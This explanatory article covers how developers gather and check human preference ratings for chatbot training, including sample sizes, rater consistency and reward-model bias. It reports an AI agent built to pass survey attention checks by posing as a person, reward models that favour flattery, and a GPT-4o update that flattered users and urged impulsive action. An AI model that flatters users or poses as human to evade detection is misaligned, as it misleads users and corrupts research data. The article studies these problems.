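Zhang and colleagues propose a solution called negatively correlated sampling. They ask one model to write all four answers together and tell it to make them "represent diverse values". Since the model can see what it has already written, one secular answer makes another less likely. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60 percent, and the share with a survival answer to 53 percent.

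To test whether a lack of variety in the answers affects training, the researchers took the opening messages from PRISM and tried three sets of answers, which were ordinary ones from a single model, the original ones from 21 models, and deliberately different ones from a single model. An AI judge chose between the answers using a fixed preference, such as for the more traditional one. After a model was fine-tuned on these choices, the same judge compared it with the old model. With ordinary answers, whether they came from one model or 21, the new model won about half the time, so it had learned almost nothing. With the deliberately different answers, it won roughly 70 to 90 percent of the time. The experiment shows that training can fail when the answers lack variety, even if the rater is perfectly consistent. It doesn't show how well training would work with real people, who are less consistent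 than the judge.

Zhang and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, which contains 233,319 comparisons. A separate group of 3,603 hired annotators, from the same five countries as the 15,000 survey respondents, made the comparisons by choosing among four answers in each turn of a conversation. In the opening turn, three answers were deliberately different and one was ordinary.

Whoever writes the instruction decides which differences people can express. A request for diverse values may produce a religious and a secular answer to the café question, both flattering. A developer interested in candour would have to ask for answers that differ in candour. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their two contrasts don't cover all human values.

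### Reweighting to population shares

The groups behind these data sets match their populations on different features:

| | People | Source | Matched or weighted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 | Prolific | Age, gender and ethnicity, in the US and UK samples only |
| Community Alignment, survey | 15,000 | YouGov | Age, gender, education and region, plus race in the US |
| Community Alignment, comparisons | 3,603 | Data-labelling platform | Age, gender and ethnicity, in a subset of 2,215 people |
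| HUMAINE | 23,404 | Prolific | Age, ethnicity and politics |

If a sample has the wrong proportions, a developer can correct them afterwards by giving some people's answers more weight. In this invented example, young people are overrepresented:

| | Under 40 | 40 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Share of raters | 70 percent | 30 percent |
| Share of the population | 45 percent | 55 percent |
| Weight (population share divided by rater share) | 0.64 | 1.83 |
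| Prefer answer A | 40 percent | 60 percent |

The raw result is 0.70 × 40 + 0.30 × 60, or 46 percent for A. Weighting by population shares gives 0.45 × 40 + 0.55 × 60, or 51 percent, so A now wins. The weighted result is less precise because it depends more heavily on a small number of older raters. With these weights, 1,000 raters give an estimate about as precise as 771 would in a sample that matched the population.

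HUMAINE uses a more elaborate version, a statistical model that estimates how good each chatbot is overall and how much each age, ethnic and political group raises or lowers that score. It then averages these adjustments, weighted by each group's share of the population. The model uses data from other groups to help estimate the adjustments for small groups, which makes those estimates more stable. Because it adds the adjustments together, it can't represent a preference that only young conservatives share.

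No version of weighting can correct for a difference that nobody recorded. Suppose heavy chatbot users make up two thirds of the raters in both age groups, but only half of the young and a quarter of the old in the population. Among the young, 30 percent of heavy users and 60 percent of the others prefer answer A. Among the old, 50 percent of heavy users and 80 percent of the others do. These numbers produce exactly the table above, but the true share who prefer A is 60 percent, not 51. Weighting by age makes each older rater count for more, but two thirds of the older raters are still heavy users.

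The developer could also have weighted by chatbot use if they had asked about it and if somebody knew how many people in the population are heavy users, which censuses don't record. The same problem applies to patience, trust in companies and a liking for surveys, which probably affect who volunteers to rate chatbots. Kirk and colleagues make a similar point about their US and UK samples, which they consider too small to be representative on features they didn't observe.

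### How many judgments are enough

Once a developer has chosen the people, a simple formula gives the number of judgments needed to detect a preference. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, calculates it as

$$n \approx \frac{2.63}{\delta^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the distance between the true share and 50 percent. With this many judgments, a test has a 90 percent chance of detecting the preference, and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if there is none. A 60–40 split, like the one in the café example, has a $\delta$ of 0.10 and needs about 263 judgments. A 52–48 split needs about 6,600. Halving the margin quadruples the number.

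Lee recommends a pilot study to estimate the margin $\delta$ by which the preferred model's share exceeds 50 percent. In his example, 56 percent of 50 judgments favour one model, so $\delta$ is 0.06 and the full study needs about 731 judgments. But a result from 50 judgments has a margin of error of about 14 points. The true share could be 70 percent, which would take only 66 judgments to detect, or there could be no preference at all. It seems safer to decide in advance how large a majority would matter. A developer who would change the model only for a majority of at least 55 percent should plan for about 1,050 judgments, whatever the pilot shows.

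Lee leaves out ties, so these judgments all have a clear winner. In HUMAINE, about 10 percent of the overall verdicts were ties, so getting 1,050 clear winners would take about 1,170 comparisons. Getting the same number on trust, ethics and safety would take 3,000 comparisons.

Lee also looked at 34 pairs of models with at least 200 clear verdicts each on Chatbot Arena. Half of the pairs differed so much that about 26 judgments would have been enough to detect the difference. Six pairs were within 10 points of an even split and would typically have needed about 500. If a study of such a pair finds no difference, it was probably too small. Narrowing the range of questions can help. Preferences varied less from question to question on MT-Bench, a fixed set of test questions, than on Arena. However, a result from a fixed set applies only to questions of that kind.

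The formula assumes that judgments are independent, which matters a great deal in close contests. For a 55–45 split, a correlation of 0.0001 between any two judgments raises the number needed from 1,051 to 1,174. With a correlation of 0.001, no number is enough, because the judgments could never carry more information than 1,000 independent ones. Lee reports practically no correlation on Arena, but his check looked for it among judgments of the same prompt, and hardly any prompt on Arena appears twice, so the check had little chance of finding it. It also wouldn't detect raters who lean the same way on every question.

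### More raters or more questions

With 1,000 judgments, researchers could have one person judge each of 1,000 questions or 20 people judge each of 50. In the invented example below, each judgment comes from a different person, half of all judgments favour candour, and the true share of people who favour it varies between questions with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The last column is for a question on which 60 percent of people prefer candour.

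| Questions | Raters per question | Typical error of the overall average | Typical error on one question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.6 points | 49 points |
| 100 | 10 | 2.5 points | 15 points |
| 50 | 20 | 3.2 points | 11 points |

Adding a new question always improves the estimate of the overall average more than adding another rater to an old question, because it also reduces the error from chance in which questions the developer picked. The estimate of opinion on a particular question improves only with more raters on it. With one rater per question, every question looks unanimous, so the developer can't tell one that splits people 60–40 from one on which everybody agrees.

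Kraus and Kroll collected ratings to choose between two filters that would stop a workplace chatbot from answering controversial questions. They took 50 questions from PRISM on which the filters disagreed. Eighty people, selected to resemble the chatbot's users, each judged ten questions, saying whether each one called for a subjective or value-based answer. This gave 800 answers, or about 16 per question. Agreement was low, at 0.21 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kraus and Kroll treat much of this disagreement as information rather than error. On most questions the answers leaned towards "yes", so they chose the stricter filter.

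They also drew smaller samples of 100, 300 and 600 answers, and found that the results came closer to those from all 800 as the samples grew. They take this as a sign that the 800 answers represent the whole population of users, but it isn't, because larger samples from any data set come closer to the full set, even if the full set is biased. Sixteen answers to a yes-or-no question also leave a typical error of about 12 percentage points. That is precise enough to show which way the answers lean on most of the 50 questions, but not on those where users are almost evenly split.

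Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, studied the same choice through simulation. They fitted a statistical model to five sets of human labels, on subjects such as toxic comments and chatbot safety, and used it to simulate one AI model whose answers followed the human pattern and another whose answers departed from it. They then checked how reliably a test could tell the two apart. For every data set, at least one way of scoring the models did so reliably with 1,000 ratings or fewer, nearly always with more than ten raters per item. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, conclude that developers should add items if they only want to know whether a model matches the majority, and add raters if they want to know whether it reflects the range of opinion.

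This helps explain two results that seem to conflict. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 ratings per item could make a comparison more reproducible than fewer ratings on more items. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. A ranking depends on averages, which benefit from more documents. Comparing one rating with two also can't show what ten or twenty would do.

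Developers can collect many people's ratings of the same prompts and also have annotators write their own. In Community Alignment, at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, which shows how opinion divides on them, while annotators' own prompts add variety.

All these calculations become too optimistic when the same people rate many items. A strict rater who labels 20 comments makes all 20 look worse, so those labels carry less information than labels from 20 different people. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect by tracking who gave which rating. In one collection of social media comments, which raters had labelled in batches of 20, it seemed that 500 ratings were enough to tell two models apart by majority vote, but accounting for the batches raised the number to 2,500. It was this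 high even though the difference between the models was large, with 30 percent of the worse one's answers scrambled. A developer with a fixed budget should therefore spread the ratings over more people, until recruiting and training another rater costs more than the extra independence is worth.

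## Checking what the answers measure in each setting

A developer can collect ratings from thousands of people and still not know whether those people had an opinion on the question. Someone who has never thought about how blunt an adviser should be will still choose one of the two café answers, because they can't continue without choosing. A participant in a supervised session has more time to think, but may be trying to please the researcher.

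### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues sort answers into four kinds, according to how much they reveal about a person's values. The café examples are invented:

| Kind of answer | What happened | In the café case | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no view and answers to get through the task | Clicks on flattery because it came first | Leave it out or give it less weight |
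| Constructed preference | The person builds a view on the spot from whatever stands out | Notices the rent today and picks candour, but might have noticed the user's nerves instead | Improve the question and treat the answer with caution |
| Measurement artifact | The person misreads the task or the scale | Thinks the task is to rate the café | Fix the question or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | The person holds a real view, though perhaps not a firm one | Once quit a job on bad advice and wants warnings | Train on it |

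A single click looks the same in all four cases, so the tests involve asking again. In a repetition test, a person rates the same item a second time. A rewording test changes the phrasing but not the content, and an order test swaps the positions of the two answers. The result of each of these three tests is the share of repeats on which the answers match. On a 100-point scale, answers within 15 points of each other can count as a match. Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest comparing a person's answers to different items about the same value.

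Someone who flips a coin between two answers will match their earlier choice about half the time, so matches on a few repeated questions are weak evidence that a rater is consistent. With 20 repeated questions and a pass mark of 15 matches, about 2 percent of coin-flippers would pass, and about 7 percent of people who make the same choice 85 percent of the time would fail.

The order test can also correct a result. Suppose a fifth of the café crowd has no view and always clicks on the left, and 60 percent of the others prefer candour. If the flattering answer is always on the left, candour gets 0.8 × 60, or 48 percent, the same as the crowd's result in the earlier error calculation. If the candid answer is always on the left, it gets 68 percent. The 20-point gap is the share of people who always click on the left, and dividing 48 by 0.8 recovers the 60 percent. Even without this correction,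 a developer who shows each order to half the crowd gets 58 percent overall, which is close to 60, but no calculation can show what the left-clickers would think if they read the answers.

All these tests miss raters who consistently answer a different question from the one the developer intended. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Both will give the same answers each time, and their disagreement about the café will look like a difference in values. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing a few raters about how they understood the question, which is a good use of an in-depth study.

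### Testing two data sets

Ghafouri and colleagues ran the repetition test on PRISM, the international collection of chatbot ratings by online participants. They found 683 pairs in which one person had rated near-identical material twice. In 136 pairs (19.9 percent), the two scores differed by at least 15 points. One person rated the same reply to "Hello", "Hi there! How can I help you today?", three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100.

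The second data set is from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people on Prolific rated 150 requests to an AI from 0 (benign) to 100 (maximum harm). No request appears twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared people's scores within seven pairs of similar requests. In 35.7 percent of 673 comparisons, the same person's two scores were at least 15 points apart.

Both percentages probably overstate how often people contradict themselves. The two chatbot answers were identical in only 65 of PRISM's 136 inconsistent pairs. In PluriHarms, four of the seven pairs differ in ways that should affect the score, such as how graphic a description of animal abuse the user wants. About 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" comparisons went in the direction the researchers expected, according to the classification in the paper's appendix.

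A stricter count gives 11.6 percent. It includes only differences of more than 30 points between equivalent requests, and differences of more than 15 points in the wrong direction between requests that were not equivalent. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another version of it. But a single researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and on average the raters scored the first reactor request 15 points higher, so many raters may have seen a real difference between the two versions.

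The requests were also unusually hard to judge. Li, Mire and colleagues had a language model write versions of each request at 11 levels of harm, then took nearly two thirds of their 150 requests from the middle three levels. People may well be more consistent when judging clear cases.

To see which kinds of answer produced the contradictions, Ghafouri and colleagues examined the 44 PRISM pairs in which the prompt, the model and its response were identical. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. In one pair classified as a constructed preference, a person gave 87 and 54 to the same non-committal response about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

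Forty-four cases is a small sample, and the method partly determines the result. Ghafouri and colleagues asked whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They decided that nobody could about a greeting, so they classified every contradiction about greetings as a non-attitude. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently, and that a study of contradictions alone can't show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings. The contradictions about greetings might also come from comparison, since PRISM showed up to four answers to an opening message and a person could have scored the same greeting lower when a warmer one was next to it.

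### Why the errors don't cancel

Ghafouri and colleagues split the PluriHarms raters into a more consistent and a less consistent half, and found that the less consistent half rated the requests 13.2 points less harmful on average. A large sample would average out inconsistent raters' errors if they were too harsh as often as too lenient, but adding more people doesn't remove a lean toward leniency.

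Removing the inconsistent raters reportedly flips the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of requests, but this figure seems too high. According to the appendix, 17 verdicts flip when only the consistent half votes, and 11 flip when only the inconsistent half does. Seventeen of 150 requests is 11 percent, while the two counts together make 28, or nearly 19 percent. Similarly, removing the inconsistent half would raise the average score by about 6.6 points, not 13.2, because the full average already includes the consistent half.

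A bigger problem is how this analysis defines "inconsistent". Since PluriHarms has no repeated requests, Ghafouri and colleagues measured how much a person's scores vary within a theme such as self-harm, compared with random groups of the same person's scores. Suppose two people rate the same five requests on one theme, from mild to severe, and their scores on other themes vary equally. One gives 90, 90, 95, 95 and 95, and the other gives 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. The second person counts as less consistent and has a much lower average (60 against 93), but may just have paid more attention to differences in severity. Some of the link between inconsistency and leniency could therefore come from the measure itself.

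Random answers bias ratings by pulling average scores towards the middle of the scale, just as they pull the split in a two-way choice towards 50 percent. If a fifth of the crowd answers at random, a dangerous request that attentive raters score at 85 averages 78, and a harmless one they score at 10 averages 18.

Developers can't avoid unstable raters by recruiting different groups, since age, education, politics and personality barely predicted inconsistency. Filtering them out afterwards could replace measurement error with selection bias if the filter mostly removes lenient people, whose ratings can be real opinions. Li, Mire and colleagues found that more educated, male and liberal raters tended to see less harm, although raters' traits explained only about 2 percent of the variation in scores.

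Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention doesn't fully explain the contradictions, because people who pass attention checks contradict themselves too. They agree that a richer statistical model could help account for the errors, but argue that it can't recover a view the rater never held. They leave open whether filtering or reweighting unstable raters would improve a trained model, which is what a developer would most want to know before discarding data.

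Checking whether raters give the same answer twice is cheap. One proposal is to repeat 5 to 8 percent of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and to collect 15 to 20 repeats per person. In the example given, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 job. This works for hired raters who judge hundreds of pairs, but not for a product user who clicks once.

### Golden questions and repeated questions

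Many data-labelling projects use golden questions, which are items with a known answer that the developer mixes in with the rest. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that a good golden question has a clear answer and looks like an ordinary item. They select the pairs on which an existing reward model's predictions are most confident. The café pair, at 60–40, splits people too evenly to be a good choice, but a pair that splits them 95–5 would do.

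They tested this on Prolific with 90 people. Some received golden questions chosen this way, and others received obvious checks such as "Please select the first option". People who got all their golden questions right were more accurate on the other items than people who missed at least one, and this gap was wider than the gap between people who passed and failed the obvious checks. But requiring a perfect score would exclude many careful raters. If they agree with the expected answer 95 percent of the time, only 60 percent of them will get ten out of ten. Allowing one miss lets 91 percent of them pass, along with about 1 percent of people who answer by coin flip.

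A more serious drawback of choosing golden questions with a reward model is that it can penalise careful people with unusual tastes, as Cai and Li's filter for product users can. This is because the model's confidence may be highest where it has learned what the majority likes. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest that experts screen the candidate questions, which seems essential for café-like topics.

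Another common check is to have an expert redo some of a rater's work, but this fails where taste matters. If a population splits 60–40 on a question, two careful people chosen at random agree only 52 percent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Someone flipping a coin would agree with the expert 50 percent of the time, so it would take thousands of comparisons to tell a careful rater from a coin-flipper. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, therefore propose checking whether raters give the same answer when asked the same question twice. A person with a settled view should do so even if they disagree with the expert.

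They also study how to pay raters based on such checks. A bonus for reaching a pass mark rewards people for doing just enough to reach it. In their model, pay that rises in proportion to measured quality approaches the ideal result faster than such a bonus does as the number of checks grows.

### Answers written by AI

All these checks depend on the assumption that a person is answering. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI system that fills in surveys by itself. It takes on a persona with an age, income and education, remembers its previous answers, waits as long as a person would need to read, and types with mistakes and corrections. It passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 attention checks. On a question where humans were supposed to type 17 and AI models the first digits of pi, it typed 17 every time. It could also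 guess what a researcher hoped to find and give matching answers.

Westwood's study showed that AI could corrupt a survey, but not how often it does. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) distinguish people who use AI to help write their answers, AI agents that someone sends to a survey link, and agents that run their own accounts on a survey platform without human help. They argue that Westwood tested an agent only on a survey, whereas an agent with its own account would also have to pass identity checks and build up a credible history. The journal that had published Westwood's study rejected the reply. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues include one person who works for Prolific and another who used to advise it.

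Prolific also funded a study that found little AI use. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the study's detection tool flagged fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16 percent of the 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Westwood objected that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and had not let outsiders examine the tool.

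More convincing evidence came in October 2026. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, gave the same survey to 211 people in person and to participants on seven platforms. They tried 12 detection tests and kept the five that people rarely failed and AI agents often did. These looked for inhuman typing, answers that were too knowledgeable, and obedience to instructions in transparent text that only software would read. The fifth was reCAPTCHA, a standard tool for spotting bots. (Traditional attention checks were useless, because people and AI both passed.)

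| Source | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|
| In person | 2.4 percent |
| Prolific | 6.0 percent |
| Verasight | 8.6 percent |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8 percent |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8 percent |
| Clickworker | 14.3 percent |
| Qualtrics | 19.6 percent |
| Mechanical Turk | 41.0 percent |

Prolific's rate was not significantly different from the in-person rate. Failing a test doesn't prove that AI gave the answers, since people at home may look things up or paste text. Some agents could also have gone undetected. An expert with full knowledge of the tests designed an agent that was never caught, but it took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1. That cost would deter someone who wants the fee, but not a company or government that wants to change the result. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues recommend changing the tests regularly so that nobody can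 prepare for them.

Typing was the most effective test, but a rater who clicks to choose between two chatbot answers types nothing, so a developer would have to add a written question or rely on the other tests. Some supposed bots are actually people. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes people in other countries, many with little English, who take surveys for money and share tips on getting into them.

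Written reasons are probably at greater risk from AI use than clicks are. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026) reports a pilot study on Prolific in which 45 percent of participants copied or pasted on a page with an open question. That doesn't show that all of them used AI, but *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (2026) puts reported AI use at close to a third in crowd work that involves a lot of text. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues concede that their tests may miss people who use AI only for help.

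AI help can also change what people appear to think. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (2025) compared answers people wrote before ChatGPT existed with answers from AI models, and found that the AI answers were more alike and more positive. If people use AI to explain why they chose the flattering café answer, a developer might therefore find more agreement among their reasons than exists.

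Different checks catch different problems, as this table of likely results shows:

| Rater | Same pair again, order swapped | Golden questions | Tests for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks at random | Fails about half the time | Fails | Passes |
| Always clicks on the left | Fails | Fails if the right answer changes sides | Passes |
| Reads carefully but has no settled view on candour | Often fails | Passes | Passes |
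| Has a firm but unusual taste | Passes | May fail | Passes |
| AI agent | Probably passes | Probably passes | Usually fails |

A developer who relies on golden questions alone will keep the AI agent and may discard the person with the unusual taste.

### What changes in the laboratory

Meeting participants in person almost rules out AI agents as respondents. *Public opinion trends in American society* makes this point about two long-running US surveys that interview people face to face, and quotes Westwood's suggestion that researchers return to such interviews and to student samples. These options differ a great deal, since the US surveys draw a fresh sample each time, while student samples bring back an old problem.

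In *The weirdest people in the world?* (2010), Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan reviewed how psychologists drew conclusions about human nature. They cite a count of studies in leading journals, in which 96 percent of participants came from Western industrialised countries with 12 percent of the world's population. Many were undergraduates. These groups often differed from people elsewhere, even in how strongly they experienced some optical illusions and what they considered a fair division of money. Some findings do hold everywhere, but researchers can't tell which ones by studying only students. Similarly, every reader in the eye-tracking study of chatbot answers had at least a master's degree, so researchers can't tell from that study alone which findings hold for people with less education.

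Participants also try to work out what a study is about. Someone who spends an hour being asked about the rent in a café plan may conclude that a good participant prefers the candid answer. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) tested how much such beliefs change answers. They told some participants that the researchers expected a high response and others that they expected a low one, so that the results would bracket the answer people would give without pressure. The effect averaged a modest 0.13 standard deviations across 11 standard tasks. But they ran the experiments online, and a supervisor in the same room may exert more pressure. A lab can reduce that pressure by letting people answer out of the supervisor's sight.

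Participants are also judging advice about someone else's decision to quit a job. A person may easily approve of honest advice for a stranger but might want encouragement about their own plan. Raters hired online are in the same position. Asking people to bring a real question of their own helps, but then no two participants judge the same answers.

People may also change their choices because they know an AI will learn from them. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) tested this in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money. If the other player accepts, both get their shares, and if not, neither gets anything. Refusing a low offer therefore costs money but punishes unfairness.

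In five experiments, participants responded to offers, and some learned that their choices would train an AI to make offers. This group refused unfair offers more often, whether or not they would benefit from the training themselves. They still behaved differently when they came back for another session and heard that their choices would no longer train an AI. Treiman, Ho and Kool conclude that the new behaviour had become a habit.

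The training group's answers are wrong for a developer who wants to know how people bargain, but a developer who wants to know how people think an AI should bargain might prefer them.

The effect also occurs outside the laboratory, since many online raters know what their clicks are for. Hiding the purpose from them would be hard to justify. Developers could instead ask one random group of raters which answer they would like to receive and another group which answer an AI should give, then measure how much the results differ.

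### The same task in two settings

Medlar, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Critiquing-based Modeling of Subjective Preferences*, cite three earlier studies as evidence that crowdsourced preferences agree closely with those from controlled laboratories, which is fairly reassuring for simple judgments. In one of these studies, people judged the appearance of patients after cleft lip surgery. That judgment takes a few seconds, and everything relevant is in the picture. The café answers require people to read a plan and compare two figures, so there is more for a hurried rater to miss.

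Experts and crowds don't always agree. Medlar and colleagues found that one software developer's image preferences differed from those of a group. They also point out that a surgeon or patient can be biased when judging an operation, so some researchers turn to crowds. In the café example, an accountant can better judge whether the rent is affordable, but has no special authority on how gently to break the news.

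In the more recent AI detection study, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues asked all participants how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 in person. After the researchers removed the flagged responses, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, no longer significantly different from the in-person result. But about a quarter of the gap remained, and only about 60 Mechanical Turk responses were left, too few to show that the two groups agree. People who use AI to answer surveys also presumably find it more acceptable, so removing them would lower the average even if every one of them was human and sincere.

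Two methods can give similar answers that are both wrong. Medlar and colleagues asked 60 academics at a conference to estimate the number of jelly beans in a jar. Direct guesses averaged 466. A second method, which asked each person whether there were more or fewer beans than a random number, gave 455. The two estimates did not differ significantly in statistical terms, but both were more than 100 below the true count of 568.

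Most comparisons also change both the people and the setting. In the earlier error calculation, the lab's 65 percent for candour and the crowd's 48 percent came from different people in different settings. A developer could separate the two effects by inviting a random sample of the crowd to the careful sessions, provided nearly everyone invited takes part. If this sample averages 60 percent, the setting accounts for 12 of the 17 points and the lab's narrow pool of participants for the other 5. If it still averages 48 percent, the whole gap comes from who took part.

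## Tracing the biases of the data into the trained model

A language model trained on the crowd's ratings, where 48 percent favoured candour, would also learn to flatter other people who have risky plans. Each kind of error in the data leaves traces in either the ratings or the reward model, and a developer can look for them before release.

### Models trained on different people

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether the choice of raters changes a model. They recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany through Prolific and asked each to rate five answers to prompts about gender. All the answers came from one small chatbot without safety filters. About three people rated each answer, using a five-point scale for how toxic, emotionally aware, sensitive, stereotyped and helpful it was.

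*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* reports that men rated the answers 18 percent less toxic than women did, and that Black participants rated them 44 percent more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages are differences in odds, as the regression tables in the paper's extended version show. For example, if 30 percent of women called an answer toxic, about 26 percent of men would.

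Ali and colleagues then fine-tuned seven open models, using equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each comparison. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the results from 0 to 1.

| Models compared | Quality | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on women's ratings, compared with men's | Toxicity | 0.035 lower |
| Trained on liberals' ratings, compared with conservatives' | Emotional awareness | 0.049 higher |
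| Trained on White participants' ratings, compared with Black participants' | Emotional awareness | 0.046 higher |

The last two rows are surprising because conservative and Black participants had seen more emotional awareness in the original answers. Perhaps people who readily call an answer emotionally aware give the model fewer contrasts to learn from. Or GPT-4o-mini may score emotional awareness more as White and liberal raters do. Two experts agreed with its scores 85 percent of the time on a sample of 50 answers, but they can't represent every group. The experiment shows that the choice of raters changes a model's behaviour. To find out whether a model suits the people whose ratings trained it, researchers would have to show those people its answers.

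Technical choices had larger effects. The next comparison used everyone's toxicity ratings and varied only how the researchers handled disagreement:

| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | 0.242 |
| The average for each answer | 0.229 |
| The majority vote | 0.158 |
| One rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Only unanimous ratings | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating worked 53 percent better than majority voting, which Ali and colleagues take as a sign that disagreement carries information about safety. Some of the benefit probably comes from having more data. Raters disagreed in about 85 percent of cases, so keeping only the unanimous ones discards most of the data. With three raters and five options, all three raters must also often choose differently, which makes the majority vote a random pick. That would explain why majority voting did little better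 than using one rater. Averaging the ratings evens out some of the chance differences between raters, and it worked almost as well as keeping every rating. The results therefore support averaging more clearly than the idea that dissenting views make models safer.

The rating scale mattered less. Training on the five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.225 after the researchers merged them into three points and 0.198 after they reduced them to agree or disagree. The two-point version also left out all neutral ratings, so again some of the difference may come from having less data. Still, the result suggests that projects lose useful information when they collect detailed ratings but train on a yes or no.

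A developer can also examine the data before training. For *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024), five researchers read 6,501 items from Anthropic's early public feedback data and labelled each with the main value it expressed. Information seeking was the most common at 37 percent, followed by knowledge at 31 percent. Well-being and peace made up 6 percent, and justice and rights 3 percent. Obi and colleagues then trained a classifier to label the full data set and two others. People who checked 500 of its labels accepted 84 percent of them.

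Such a profile mostly reflects what people ask chatbots about. In the Anthropic data, the classifier also counted chosen and rejected answers together, so a data set in which raters always chose the flattering answer would have the same profile as one in which they always rejected it. It is more useful to count how often a feature appears in chosen and rejected answers separately.

### Lists, jargon and flattery

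A hurried rater can see at a glance that an answer is long, neatly formatted or friendly, but checking its facts takes effort. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) looked for the effects of such features in 2,500 comparisons from a widely used collection of training data. When only one of two answers contained a list, annotators had chosen the answer with the list 65.5 percent of the time. When only one contained technical jargon, they had chosen that answer 54.4 percent of the time.

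These counts don't show that the features caused the choice, since a good answer may happen to contain a list. To isolate each feature, Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite answers to be longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. They then had the model rewrite each altered answer back to a plain version, so that any quirks introduced by rewriting would affect both versions. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with those of four reward models and three general-purpose models acting as judges.

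The models conflicted with the human majority in 39.4 percent of tests. For vagueness and jargon, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time, which is worse than chance. The general-purpose models preferred the flattering version in roughly 75 to 85 percent of pairs, compared with about 50 percent for the human majority. The reward models preferred it slightly less often than people did.

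The models don't account for all of the 39.4 percent, because the majority vote of three people is a rough measure of what most people prefer. If the population splits 60–40 on a pair, as on the café pair, the majority of three randomly chosen people will pick the less popular answer 35 percent of the time. A model that always picked the more popular answer would then seem to conflict with people in 35 percent of tests. The comparison of correlations is more convincing because it shows a difference in direction. On average, the five features had a correlation of −0.12 with people's choices, which is a slight preference against them, and +0.36 with a reward model's.

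One explanation is that features people don't care about, or even dislike, often appear together with features they want. An annotator may choose an expert's answer despite its jargon, and the reward model then learns to score jargon higher as well as expertise.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to break the link by adding training pairs. They took comparisons in which neither answer had a given feature, had GPT-4o add it to the losing answer, and kept the original winner as the winner. A reward model trained on these pairs sees the feature lose again and again. Conflicts with the human majority fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, and the models' scores on RewardBench hardly changed. Nearly all the improvement came from two features:

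| Feature added | Change in conflicts with the human majority (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Flattery | +3.8 |
| Lists | +4.7 |

The repair slightly worsened the match with human preferences on flattery and lists. The reward models had favored these no more than people did, and the new pairs pushed them below the human level. If the developer wants to match people's quick choices, the reward model now undervalues flattery, but it may have improved if the target is people's considered views.

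The repair works only for features someone has thought to look for. A developer who suspects that the reward model favors flattery can copy the candid café answer, add "What a thoughtful plan!" at the top, and see whether the score rises. Repeating this over a few hundred answers takes little effort, and a consistent rise of, say, 0.3 points shows how much a compliment raises the reward model's score.

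### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

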